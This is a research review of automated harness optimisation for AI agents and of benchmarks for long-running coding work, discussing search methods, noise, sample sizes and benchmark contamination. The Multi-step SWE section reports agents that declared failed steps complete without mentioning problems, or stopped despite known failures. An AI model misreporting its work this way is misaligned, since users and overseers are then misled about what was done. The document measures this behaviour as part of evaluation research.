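An ablation tests a change a researcher has already thought of. In an automated search, a language model comes up with changes to the harness, tries them one after another and keeps those that seem to work. The model that does the tasks stays the same, so search experiments show how far a score can move when somebody optimises a harness for a particular set of tasks.

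Most searches repeat the same loop. An agent attempts some tasks in the current harness. A second agent, the optimiser, reads the logs to find out why attempts failed or cost too much, then edits the harness's code or instructions. The first agent tries the new version on a few tasks as a cheap screening, and the search keeps or discards that version depending on the results. Some methods skip the screening and test every version on the full set of tasks.

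### Two searches on Terminal-Bench

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave the optimiser (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) a folder with the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier version of the harness. A typical search tries about 60 versions over 20 rounds. On text classification, the best version scored 56.7% when the optimiser could read the logs, 41.3% when it saw only code and scores, and 38.7% when it saw code, scores and summaries in place of the logs.

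On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search started from two strong open harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Opus 4.6, the resulting harness solved 76.4% of the 89 tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a gain of about one and a half tasks. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6%, compared with 33.7%. Lee and colleagues used the same tasks for the search and the measurement because they thought splitting such a small benchmark would weaken the search, but they checked the new harness for text copied from particular tasks.

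The other experiments tested the final harnesses on new tasks, where the gains persisted but were smaller. The classification harness beat the best human-designed one by 7.7 percentage points on new examples from the same three datasets, and by 2.9 points on nine datasets that the search had never used. In mathematics, a harness that looks up similar solved problems raised the average accuracy of five models on 200 new olympiad problems from 34.1% to 38.8%, compared with 37.5% for an ordinary keyword search.

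In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a harness whose only tool was a shell and used an optimiser to edit it. For each edit, the optimiser had to predict which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. The predictions were checked in the next round, and edits that had failed were reversed. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, GPT-5.4's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% in Codex. About a third of the predicted fixes came true, five times the rate of random guessing. The optimiser was much worse at predicting breakages, identifying only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke.

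Lin and colleagues then added each new part to the original harness by itself. A file of lessons from earlier attempts added 5.6 points, new tools added 3.3, and code that runs automatically between steps added 2.2. The new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points. With 89 tasks, the smaller differences could be noise. The three gains total 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 points added by the complete harness. Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to several parts making the agent repeat the same checks.

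The finished harness also raised other models' scores on the same tasks by 2.3 to 10.1 points. It helped much less on different tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the finished harness and 75.2% with the original shell-only harness, a difference of two tasks, but it used 12% fewer tokens with the finished one.

### ParetoSaddler

Qian and colleagues designed ParetoSaddler to keep useful fixes that raise cost, such as one that stops an agent from giving up early, so that later edits can build on them and remove the extra cost. In one search, the eleventh proposal raised quality on the screening tasks from 83.7% to 87.6% and cost by 10.5%. ParetoSaddler kept it, and later versions that built on it were cheaper than any the search had found before. When Qian and colleagues repeated the search but required savings at every step, only 3 versions passed the screening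 instead of 11, and the final harness was worse.

Requiring every edit to raise quality can also block progress. In another search, the agent already solved all three screening tasks on every run, so no edit could raise its score. One edit let it fetch shorter emails filtered by date and look up several contacts at once, which cut the cost of those tasks by 40%. On a larger set of tasks, the same edit raised quality from 54.4% to 55.9% and cut the cost per task from $0.64 to $0.54.

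ParetoSaddler screens each edit on three tasks, which the old and new versions attempt three times each. It then applies the Bayesian bootstrap, a way of asking how much a result depends on a few lucky runs:

1. For each task and version, draw three random weights that add up to 1, one for each run.
2. Use these weights to average the runs' quality and cost, then average over the tasks.
3. Calculate the change in quality, Δ*Q*, and the relative change in cost, Δ*C*, from the old version to the new one.
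4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often

Δ*Q* > 0, or both Δ*C* < 0 and Δ*Q* ≥ −0.10.

If the condition holds in at least 70% of the draws, the search promotes the new version, tests it on a larger development set, and may use it as the starting point for later edits. An edit can therefore pass by improving quality, however much it costs, or by saving money without losing more than 10 points of quality. The user's preference between quality and cost can guide the search, but it doesn't rule out any version until the final choice.

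This rule is lenient: if an edit had no effect and chance moved quality and cost independently, the rule would still promote it roughly two-thirds of the time. It mainly keeps clear failures out of the more expensive test, and in one full search it let through 12 of 17 proposals. One proposal it rejected had lowered average quality by 5.6 points and average cost by 7.2%. That would have been acceptable if the averages were reliable, but nearly all the saving came from one task, where quality had also collapsed, and only 55% of the draws supported the edit. When Qian and colleagues later tested the edit on the development set anyway, it was 2.8 points worse than its predecessor and 10.7% more expensive.

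The training, development and test tasks come from different domains, so an edit that stores facts about one kind of job can't raise the final score. In ClawMark, a benchmark of office work, the optimiser learned from 50 tasks in areas such as human resources and clinical assistance. ParetoSaddler compared promoted versions on 20 tasks in areas such as real estate, and the final test used 22 tasks in e-commerce, journalism and law. GAIA2 puts an agent in simulated digital worlds that can change while it works. One world supplied 75 training tasks, another 65 development tasks, and three more supplied 300 test tasks.

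The table shows the test results and cost per task. The agent was OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 on ClawMark, and the benchmark's own simple harness with GPT-5.5 on GAIA2.

| Harness | ClawMark quality | ClawMark cost | GAIA2 quality | GAIA2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.86% | $1.17 | 56.22% | $0.78 |
| Search for quality alone | 73.86% | $1.24 | 57.33% | $0.61 |
| ParetoSaddler, best quality in development | 81.35% | $1.01 | 62.89% | $0.45 |
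| ParetoSaddler, lowest cost in development | 79.60% | $0.92 | 62.11% | $0.47 |

Searching for both quality and low cost led to better quality than searching for quality alone. One likely reason is that the optimiser can keep improving harnesses by cutting their cost once they already solve the screening tasks.

The GAIA2 result is more convincing than the ClawMark result because it covers 300 tasks, quality rose in all three test worlds, and a second complete search ended at 62.22% and $0.44. The ClawMark gain is too large to be rerun noise, since each figure averages three runs with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, but its 22 tasks are a small sample of office work.

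Identical runs on ClawMark vary by roughly a fifth in quality and a quarter in cost, so Qian and colleagues tested whether repeating the runs improves the search. The best-quality harness scored 75.71% at $0.97 with one run per task and 81.35% at $1.01 with three. The three-run search also used many more trials, which may account for part of its lead. Replacing the bootstrap with a comparison of plain averages gave 76.53% at $1.15. These ablations are weaker evidence than the main result because each compares only two searches, and a single lucky early edit could explain a difference of several points.

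### A new harness for every task

*JIT-Agent* trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write a harness for each task before another model attempts it. The harness-writing model first imitates good harnesses written by a stronger model, then learns to repair ones that crash, and finally earns rewards for harnesses that beat earlier ones on quality, speed or cost. For a travel-planning request, the trained model wrote a harness that withholds the tool for giving a final answer until the agent has collected every required fact about flights, hotels and meals.

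The paper compares these harnesses with five finished products, using two models. The table shows the two products that did best on DeepSearchQA, a set of web research questions, and AgentIF, a set of everyday tasks with detailed instructions. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Harness | DeepSearchQA score | Cost | AgentIF score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | JIT-Agent | 85.1 | $0.066 | 63.8 | $0.097 |
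| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 79.6 | $0.088 | 66.9 | $0.114 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | NanoBot | 80.4 | $0.131 | 53.1 | $0.147 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | JIT-Agent | 70.3 | $0.095 | 58.3 | $0.078 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Claude Code | 72.8 | $0.140 | 55.4 | $0.177 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | NanoBot | 74.2 | $0.197 | 43.5 | $0.187 |

JIT-Agent scores higher and costs less than all five products on DeepSearchQA with DeepSeek and on AgentIF with Qwen. In the other two cases it costs the least but doesn't score the highest. On AgentIF with DeepSeek, Claude Code scores 3.1 points higher for 1.7 cents more per task, so both are on the frontier. Claude Code is the better buy if a full score on a task is worth more than about 55 cents. On DeepSearchQA with Qwen, JIT-Agent, Claude Code and NanoBot are on the frontier.

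These figures don't show how much of the advantage comes from writing a separate harness for each task. Training began with 13 existing harnesses rebuilt in a common format, and using one of those for every task might achieve much of the saving. The paper compares JIT-Agent with only one fixed harness in that format, ReAct, which is the simplest of the 13. JIT-Agent outscored ReAct in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 7.6 points.

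### How much of a gain is luck or fitting

Picking the best of many versions exaggerates the gain, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose a search tries *k* versions that are all equally good, and each attempts *N* tasks *R* times. If reruns flip a share φ of the tasks, a version's score has a standard deviation of about

√(φ/(2*NR*)),

and the best of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. With 89 tasks, two attempts at each and a flip rate of 13%, that is 2.9 points. So up to about 3 of the 7.3 points that Lin and colleagues gained could come from reporting the best of ten rounds. The bias is smaller if the versions really differ in quality. With 60 versions it would be up to 4.4 points, more than twice the lead over Terminus-KIRA that Lee and colleagues found with Opus 4.6.

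Rerunning the winner removes this bias, but the harness may still be fitted to the tasks used in the search. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* by dividing Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. They used Lin and colleagues' method with three models. The average pass rate on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search.

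This result doesn't prove that the method never produces a better harness. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds instead of ten, made one attempt per task instead of two, and switched off a component that collects ideas from public sources. Thirty-four tasks are also too few to rule out a gain of 3 or 4 points. But the result is consistent with the tiny gain on SWE-bench Verified, and together they suggest that much of the original improvement was specific to the tasks used in the search.

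Wang and colleagues also compared harness search with using the same computing budget to attempt each task several times. Without access to the tests, making five attempts per task and having the model pick the one it judged best raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while five rounds of harness search lowered it from 68.2% to 67.4%. With access to the tests, repeated attempts reached 82.0% and harness search 69.7%, but the attempts were then selected and graded using the same tests, which few users could do.

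An equal-budget comparison suits someone who has 89 tasks to solve once. A company with a steady supply of similar work could spend less on one search than on five attempts at every task, but the search is worthwhile only if its gain carries over to new tasks, and in this experiment it didn't.

The gain from automated search also depends on the starting harness. In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine models each served as the optimiser, starting from a harness with only a shell and a way to submit an answer. The best optimiser, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score on 448 new tasks from 29.7 to 46.3. Most of this gain came from web research, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5 after the optimiser built tools for searching and reading the web. On office tasks, where the shell was already useful, the score rose only from 38.4 to 41.6. Human-designed harnesses, one for each kind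 of task, scored 47.5 overall. Huang and colleagues selected tasks on which better harnesses had tended to score higher, so an ordinary sample of tasks would probably show smaller gains.

### What a search costs

Qian and colleagues report that the optimiser's edits on GAIA2 cost an average of $9.62 each to produce, or about $240 for the 25 edits in one search. Testing them costs far more, because the search allows up to 5,520 trials, which would come to about $3,300 at around $0.60 each. The finished harness saves $0.33 per task, so the savings alone would repay the search after nearly 11,000 tasks. If each additional solved task is also worth $5, break-even falls to about 5,300 tasks.

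A more expensive optimiser usually finds a better harness, but with steeply diminishing returns. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol cost over $500 per search, excluding the cost of the trials. GLM-5.2 reached 43.5 for under $40, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 39.1 for less than a dollar. Each model ran only one search, so their exact ranking is uncertain. Longer searches did better on average for the two models tested at several budgets, although some optimisers found a good harness early and then made it worse.

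### Why finished products still tie

Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent mostly tie on the same model, even though a search can add 7 or 10 points. Their developers have spent years doing by hand what these searches automate, on the kind of programming task where the products tie. Wang and colleagues also point out that a bare shell is enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. A search therefore has few failures left that a better harness could fix.

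Larger gains are possible from a strong starting point when the work is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues let agents revise their own harness while playing games, with constant feedback. VISTA, a harness made for the ARC-AGI-3 games, lets the agent rewrite only its own notes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3% on the public games with VISTA, and 77.5% when it could also change its tools and instructions. On five longer games, adding the ability to revise the harness to Claude Code raised Opus 4.8's average score from 48.3 to 54.7, and adding it to Codex raised GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8. The agents adapted to each game separately, so the experiment doesn't show that the revised harnesses would help with anything else.

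Nobody had tuned OpenClaw for ClawMark's office jobs either. Many of ParetoSaddler's edits there targeted ordinary waste, such as looking for unavailable web tools or delegating a small job to a subagent. Removing that kind of waste can help even in domains the search didn't cover. The pattern also fits the product comparisons, where costs differed more clearly than pass rates. A company with thousands of similar tasks and an automatic way to grade them could therefore gain more from tuning its current harness than from switching products.

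## Why one-shot tasks miss long-running work, and benchmarks that test it

Nearly all the experiments so far used one-shot tasks, in which the agent starts from a clean state, works alone on a self-contained problem and gets one grade at the end. Programmers also use agents for long-running work, where each request builds on what the agent did before. Two harnesses that score the same on one-shot tasks may differ on long-running work, because some features of a full product matter only after the first request.

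### What a one-shot task leaves out

In the Django username task, the agent receives code that experienced developers wrote and reviewed, changes one pattern and never works on the project again. If it leaves a clumsy workaround, no later task in the benchmark depends on that code. In long-running work, the agent may have to extend the workaround the following week.

A new session usually begins with an empty conversation, so the harness determines what the agent knows about its earlier work. The agent might get nothing, a file of notes or a summary. If a session stays open, the harness may compact the conversation many times. If each compaction has a 90% chance of preserving a particular instruction, the instruction has only a 59% chance of surviving five compactions. A short bug fix often ends before the first compaction, so it can't test how well the harness summarises.

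Requirements also change, and the agent then has to work out which old behaviour to keep. Sessions crash or run out of time, and a later session has to continue from half-finished files. A person watching the work may also be able to point out a mistake before the agent builds on it.

### Illustration 1: reliability over 20 steps

Suppose a job has 20 dependent steps and fails if any of them fails. In one harness the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and in another 97%. If the steps are independent, the chances of finishing the whole job are

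0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% and 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%.

A benchmark of 500 separate tasks would usually miss a difference of 2 percentage points, but over 20 steps that difference grows to 18 points. A tie on short tasks therefore doesn't rule out a large difference on long jobs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested the assumption that success falls by a constant factor with each added step. It held in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

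The independence assumption leaves out three things. Some jobs are harder than others at every step. If the agent has 99% reliability on half the jobs and 91% on the rest, the average is still 95%, but it finishes 48% of jobs instead of 36%. An early mistake can also make later steps harder, which doesn't change the chance of a perfect job but leaves an imperfect one in a worse state. And the agent may notice a mistake and repair it, so a failed step need not ruin the job. A harness could help a lot with repairs even if it doesn't make the average step more reliable.

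### Illustration 2: the preamble over 300 steps

The table shows the input tokens over *n* steps for Claude Code, whose preamble (*P*) is 16,600 tokens, and mini-SWE-agent, whose preamble is 800. It uses the earlier formula, *nP* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2, with *d* = 1,000 new tokens per step for both.

| Work | Long preamble | Short preamble | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps, one session | 0.93 million | 0.46 million | 2.0 |
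| 300 steps, one session | 49.8 million | 45.1 million | 1.1 |
| 300 steps, 20 sessions of 15 | 7.1 million | 2.3 million | 3.0 |

In one long session, the growing history outweighs the preamble and the two harnesses send almost the same amount. With a new session every 15 steps, the preamble matters more than ever, although both totals are far lower. (A new session may need extra steps to reread the code, which the table ignores.)

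The harness with the long preamble sends more input in every row because *d* is the same for both. If the other harness passed on more command output and added 1,500 tokens per step, it would send less input for the first 64 steps and more from then on. So a cost ranking from short tasks may not hold on long ones.

These totals leave out compaction, which a session of 300 steps would probably need. If compaction kept the history to 50,000 tokens on average, the ratio would settle at about 1.3 (66,600 to 50,800 tokens per call) instead of continuing to fall towards 1.

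### Chains of multi-hour requests

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each, for a total of 574 steps. Each step is a substantial request with its own hidden tests and a time limit of two to four hours. After the first step, the agent starts each new step from the code it left at the end of the previous one. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it release by release to Lua 5.5. In others, it adds features to a database engine, moves an old web application to newer software, or speeds up a cryptography library without changing its output.

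The agent solves a task only if every step passes. Nine models attempted each task four times.

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved (95% interval) | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 18.5% (11.6 to 25.7) | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 17.8% (9.8 to 26.1) | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | mini-SWE-agent | 10.1% (5.8 to 15.2) | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 10.1% (5.1 to 15.9) | 37.7% |
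| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 6.9% (2.9 to 12.0) | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Code | 6.5% (2.9 to 10.9) | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Claude Code | 4.0% (1.1 to 7.6) | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | Claude Code | 2.9% (0.4 to 6.5) | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | 1.4% (0.0 to 4.0) | 13.9% |

Each model ran in only one harness, so the experiment can't show how much the harness contributed. The five models in Claude Code can be compared with one another, but GPT-6.1 Sol's tie with Gemini 4 Argon could reflect the models, the harnesses or the lower effort setting that Gemini used.

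Most attempts go wrong early. Averaged over the models, 35% of attempts have passed every step so far in the first fifth of a task, but only 9% have in the last fifth. The sharpest drop is between the first and second fifths. Models pass 70.2% of steps that follow a passed step and 14.1% of steps that follow a failed one. Some of that gap exists because failures are concentrated in hard tasks and weak models. Zeng and colleagues plan to start each step from a correct solution to the previous ones, which would distinguish the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of the step itself.

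The results also show that assuming steps succeed independently can be misleading. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would solve only about 1% of tasks with eight steps, the median length. It actually solved 18.5% of all tasks because the steps it passed were concentrated in the same tasks.

Few failures came from a lack of time, since only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it stopped despite naming specific failures or missing features. Agents that passed had often checked their work against something independent. In a task about encrypted connections, a successful Opus 5.5 attempt found and built a public conformance suite, while a failed Gemini attempt tested only against one existing program. A stricter rule for when an agent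 may stop might therefore help, but no experiment here varied that rule.

The low solve rates partly reflect a demanding standard. In the optimisation tasks, the code at each step must run faster than a reference solution, and in 88% of the failed steps the code produced correct output but ran too slowly. Such code could still be useful to a developer.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of working on agent-written code. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent gets each request in a new conversation, continues from the code it left after the previous request, and never learns whether its work passed the hidden tests. Ten models, all run in mini-SWE-agent, attempted every chain eight times.

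On average, the final code passed every test in 51% of attempts. The same models pass about 95% of requests when they start from the human developers' code. If each of 20 requests independently had a 95% chance of passing, all 20 would pass only 36% of the time. The actual 51% is higher because agents sometimes repair a mistake before the end. If every request has to pass the first time and no working test may break along the way, the average falls to 39%.

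Cuadron and Gupta found that the failure rate per request stays between 3 and 6% along the chain, and that compounding it reproduces the scores under the stricter rule. Illustration 1 is therefore a reasonable model of how often a chain goes wrong, but it doesn't account for what happens next, because a request on a broken codebase fails about twice as often as one on a working codebase. This is partly because some of those requests are harder, but the same requests still fail 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent starts from the developers' code. Who wrote the code matters much less than whether it works. If the agent's earlier work passes its tests, its success rate on the next request is within 4 percentage points of its rate on human code.

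In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta ran four models on 58 of the chains, varying the harness. The table shows how many chains ended with every test passing and, in brackets, how many did so under the stricter rule.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | OpenHands | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 (29) | 31 (27) | 34 (30) | 35 (29) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 (20) | 28 (21) | 32 (21) | 23 (13) |
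| Kimi K3 | 30 (19) | 27 (20) | 28 (20) | 22 (16) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 (24) | 15 (11) | 22 (15) | 24 (20) |

With every model, mini-SWE-agent completed at least as many chains as any other harness. In five of the 12 comparisons, the other harness completed significantly fewer, and no 95% interval includes a gain of more than 10 points. Under the stricter rule, Codex and OpenHands were within two chains of mini-SWE-agent with each of the first three models. Their shortfall comes mostly from chains that went wrong and never recovered, though these counts are small.

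Fuller harnesses had little chance to use some of their features in this experiment. Each harness started afresh for every request, so it couldn't benefit from managing a long conversation well. Claude Code and OpenCode weren't included. The result is good evidence that the harnesses tested don't make agents notice their own mistakes, though it is weak evidence about how they perform in sessions that stay open all day.

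External feedback helped agents more than any change of harness. Cuadron and Gupta told the agent when verification had failed and allowed one repair before the next request. This raised average completion from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Restarting the agent without the message didn't help. Naming the failing tests helped even more, and Opus 5.5 then repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round, compared with 16.8% when told only that verification had failed. Repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a working test broke.

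A harness can pass on such a message or run tests that the user supplies, but another model is a poor substitute for either. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge finished code, the models were right 53% of the time. So a person who tries out each feature may add more than a second agent, even if they are sometimes wrong. In a test with two models in one continuous conversation, wrongly rejecting one correct result in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points.

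### Memory between sessions

BOBA also suggests that starting new conversations may lower scores. In some of the side experiments, one conversation continued through the whole chain. Claude Fable 5 passed all 20 requests in 66% of those chains, compared with 36% under the stricter rule, which started a new conversation for each request. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 20 in 44%, compared with 33%. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of memory, but it is large enough to justify a direct test.

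When an agent has to start a new session, a short description of its earlier work may be more useful than a complete record. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 chains of five requests, with a new session for each request. They compared three kinds of memory using Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. Of its own earlier functions that a reference solution would use, the agent called 30% when it had no information about earlier sessions, 68% when it had a list of those functions and what they do, and 29% when it had their full source code. The list also encouraged the agent to reuse the functions, while the source code came without that encouragement, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the instruction from that of the format.

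The share of requests that passed every test stayed between 28 and 30% in all three conditions, but the amount of duplicated code differed. In 69% of chains with the list and 95% with the full source, the agent had duplicated existing logic by the fifth request. A developer might have to fix the same bug twice in such code, but a benchmark that counts only passing tests would give the three kinds of memory nearly the same score.

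Ma and colleagues tested four models in each of two harnesses in their main experiment. As in the one-shot experiments, two working harnesses produced nearly the same results. Averaged over the models, agents passed every test on 46.8% of requests in mini-SWE-agent and 47.9% in OpenCode, with little difference in duplicated code. Pass rates varied far more between models, from about 29% for Qwen3.7-plus to 69% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

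More memory can also do harm. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a harness that stores records of past episodes never improved reliability on long tasks and made six of ten models worse. *The Horizon Gap* (August 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes separating the model's contribution from the harness's as the most consequential open measurement problem it found. BOBA and work by Ma and colleagues have since partly addressed this problem, but neither isolates the effect of repeated compaction.

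### When the harness changes

The harness can also change during long-running work. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) varies the harness while keeping the model fixed, usually GPT-5. It arranges 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, EnterpriseOps-Gym and *Agents' Last Exam*, in 17 streams. In each stream, the harness gains tools in three to six stages, starting with those the most tasks need. At each stage, a new agent attempts all the tasks introduced so far with all the tools released so far. Separate streams add specialist subagents or skills, which are written procedures the agent can look up.

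The old tasks and the tools they need are still there, so a lower score on them must come from the additions or from chance. Ke and colleagues report relative drops of 12.1% as tools accumulate, 13.8% as skills do and 46.4% as subagents do. Salesforce Research's project page, *EvoHarnessBench*, lists the largest drop as 34.7%, on the subagent tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*, so the exact size of the largest drop is unclear. Agents passed 4 to 5% of those 63 tasks, or about three, so one task more or less could change the relative drop considerably.

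Overall, agents on EnterpriseOps-Gym passed 30.2% of tasks with the full catalogue of tools and 26.0% with only the tools listed as necessary for each task, probably because the lists left out some useful tools. But agents used 2.8 times as many tokens with the full catalogue. A full library of skills had almost no effect on the pass rate (18.9% in both cases) or the number of tokens, probably because the agent reads a skill only when it looks one up.

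Ke and colleagues also let agents carry lessons from one stage to the next. The best memory method raised the pass rate on EnterpriseOps-Gym from 30.2% to 38.6% but nearly doubled token use. On *Agents' Last Exam*, the same method lowered the score from 12.2% to 10.1%. Because the tasks are still one-shot, these results are better evidence of whether a product keeps working as its developers extend it than of whether an agent can build on its own work.

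### How many long tasks are enough

Long tasks are hard to build and expensive to run, so most benchmarks have few of them. Cuadron and Gupta compare the margins of error of several benchmarks, including three others that have agents make successive changes to one codebase: SlopCodeBench, SWE-Chain and SWE-Milestone.

| Benchmark | Tasks or chains | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±4.4 |
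| BOBA | 280 | ±5.8 |
| SlopCodeBench | 36 | ±15.5 |
| SWE-Chain | 12 | ±24.6 |
| SWE-Milestone | 7 | ±29.8 |

Counting steps instead of chains makes a benchmark look more precise than it is, because one early error can affect every later step. If a chain has *m* steps and the correlation between their results is ρ, *S* steps carry about as much information as

*S* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, the 574 steps of Multi-step SWE would be worth about 123 separate tasks.

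A paired comparison of two harnesses needs enough chains on which they disagree. Liu and Han calculate that, at the rerun noise they measured, a comparison on fewer than 55 tasks can't have an 80% chance of detecting any difference, however large. In BOBA's harness experiment, about 21% of chains ended differently after a harness swap. At that rate, by the rough formula used earlier, 2.8 · √(φ/*N*), the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 17 points with 58 chains and about 8 points with all 280.

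Repeated runs of long tasks soon become impractical. Agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each later step of Multi-step SWE. If all 574 steps averaged 45 minutes, one run of one configuration would take about 430 hours of agent time. Comparing two harnesses with four runs each would take over 3,400 hours.

Evaluators can save effort by measuring the noise first. At the lowest noise that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a 1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified would take 8 runs per agent instead of 36. Repeating one task many times can't replace testing a variety of tasks, though, because many runs of one job measure something different from a few runs of many jobs, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out.

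Stopping a benchmark early also works only in some cases. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks to find what share of the tasks was enough to reach the same verdict on which of two agents was better. The stopping rule allowed an error rate of 5% and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks, tau-bench 25% and SWE-bench Verified 90%. An older selection of SWE-bench tasks needed fewer when the user required a lead of 5 or 10 points instead of any lead. These figures measure agreement with the full benchmark, whose verdict may not hold on new tasks.

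Adding tasks doesn't help if the ranking depends on the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses this with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits differences in scores by their source. For a comparison of models, the standard formula for reliability is

σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MH)/*h* + σ²(MT)/*t* + σ²(E)/(*ht*)],

where *h* is the number of harnesses and *t* the number of tasks. σ²(M) is the variance between models, σ²(MH) and σ²(MT) are the interactions of model with harness and with task, and σ²(E) is everything else. More tasks shrink the last two terms but leave σ²(MH)/*h* unchanged.

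On TUA-Bench, for example, the variance between models was 7.0 and the variance from the interaction between model and harness was 7.9. With one harness, the reliability of a comparison between models could not exceed 7.0/(7.0 + 7.9), or 0.47, however many tasks the benchmark had. Four harnesses would raise the limit to 0.78. The true limits are probably higher, because some of the measured interaction is rerun noise. The same formula applies to a comparison of harnesses if M and H are swapped, so the limit then rises with the number of models tested, not the number of tasks.

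### Saturation and contamination

Even for short tasks, popular benchmarks become less useful over time. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The audit mentioned earlier had found serious flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks. Of the 138 tasks audited, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, and 18.8% had tests that checked for functions the description didn't mention. An agent that passed every task except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, so the best models were already near the highest score they could be expected to reach honestly.

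Contamination, where a model's training data includes the tasks or their solutions, can push scores past that limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't make clear, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from Django's release notes during training.

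Contamination can hide a difference between two harnesses that run the same model, though it doesn't obviously favour either one, because both benefit from what the model has memorised. A model that has memorised the fix doesn't need good search tools, and a task that passes in every harness doesn't help the evaluator decide which is better. Impossible tasks don't help either, because they fail in every harness.

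SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor, saturated even faster. According to OpenAI, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. About 30% of the tasks were broken, so the 80.3% score must have included passes on broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some tests were too weak to reject an incomplete fix, so errors in the benchmark could raise scores as well as lower them.

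Long benchmarks also draw on public code, which models may remember. In BOBA, three Claude models could reproduce 14 to 19% of sampled changes almost word for word, but they didn't complete measurably more chains from the projects they remembered. With margins of error of 12 to 18 points, the comparison could have missed a real advantage. In one library from Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues found that a median of 9% of the lines agents added also appeared in the original, some presumably by coincidence. Long tasks are at least far from saturated, as 38 of the 69 tasks in Multi-step SWE were not solved by any model.

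### Why one-shot tests are still useful

One-shot tasks are cheap and can run in parallel, while the steps in a chain of requests have to run in order. Their results are also easier to compare because every configuration starts each task from the same code. In a chain, this is true only of the first request. By the twelfth, two agents are working on different programs, and a failure may have originated at the third. A developer testing a new editing tool can learn more from rerunning a short task than from tracing such a failure.

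Chaining steps magnifies small differences in reliability, but detecting them doesn't necessarily take less work. If reruns flip 7% of tasks, it takes about 1,400 one-shot tasks to reliably distinguish a 95% success rate from 97%. Over 20 steps, that gap grows to 18 points. If 30% of chains end differently after a swap, detecting the larger gap takes about 70 chains, or 1,400 requests.

Chains are worth the extra difficulty when the evaluator suspects that harnesses differ in something a single request can't show, such as their memory or the state in which they leave the code. *Beyond pass@1* found a difference between models that short tasks didn't show. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored 74.7% and 75.8% on short tasks, but Llama was 20 points ahead on very long ones. An evaluator with a limited budget could use one-shot tasks to eliminate configurations that are clearly worse or more expensive,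 then run the long tasks on the few that remain.

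## Evidence from working codebases and daily use

The chains in Multi-step SWE and BOBA resemble a developer's week more than a single bug fix does, but automatic tests still grade the work and no person takes part. Evidence from working codebases and real users can fill some of these gaps, though much of it comes from companies with a product to sell, and little of it compares two harnesses on the same model.

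### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

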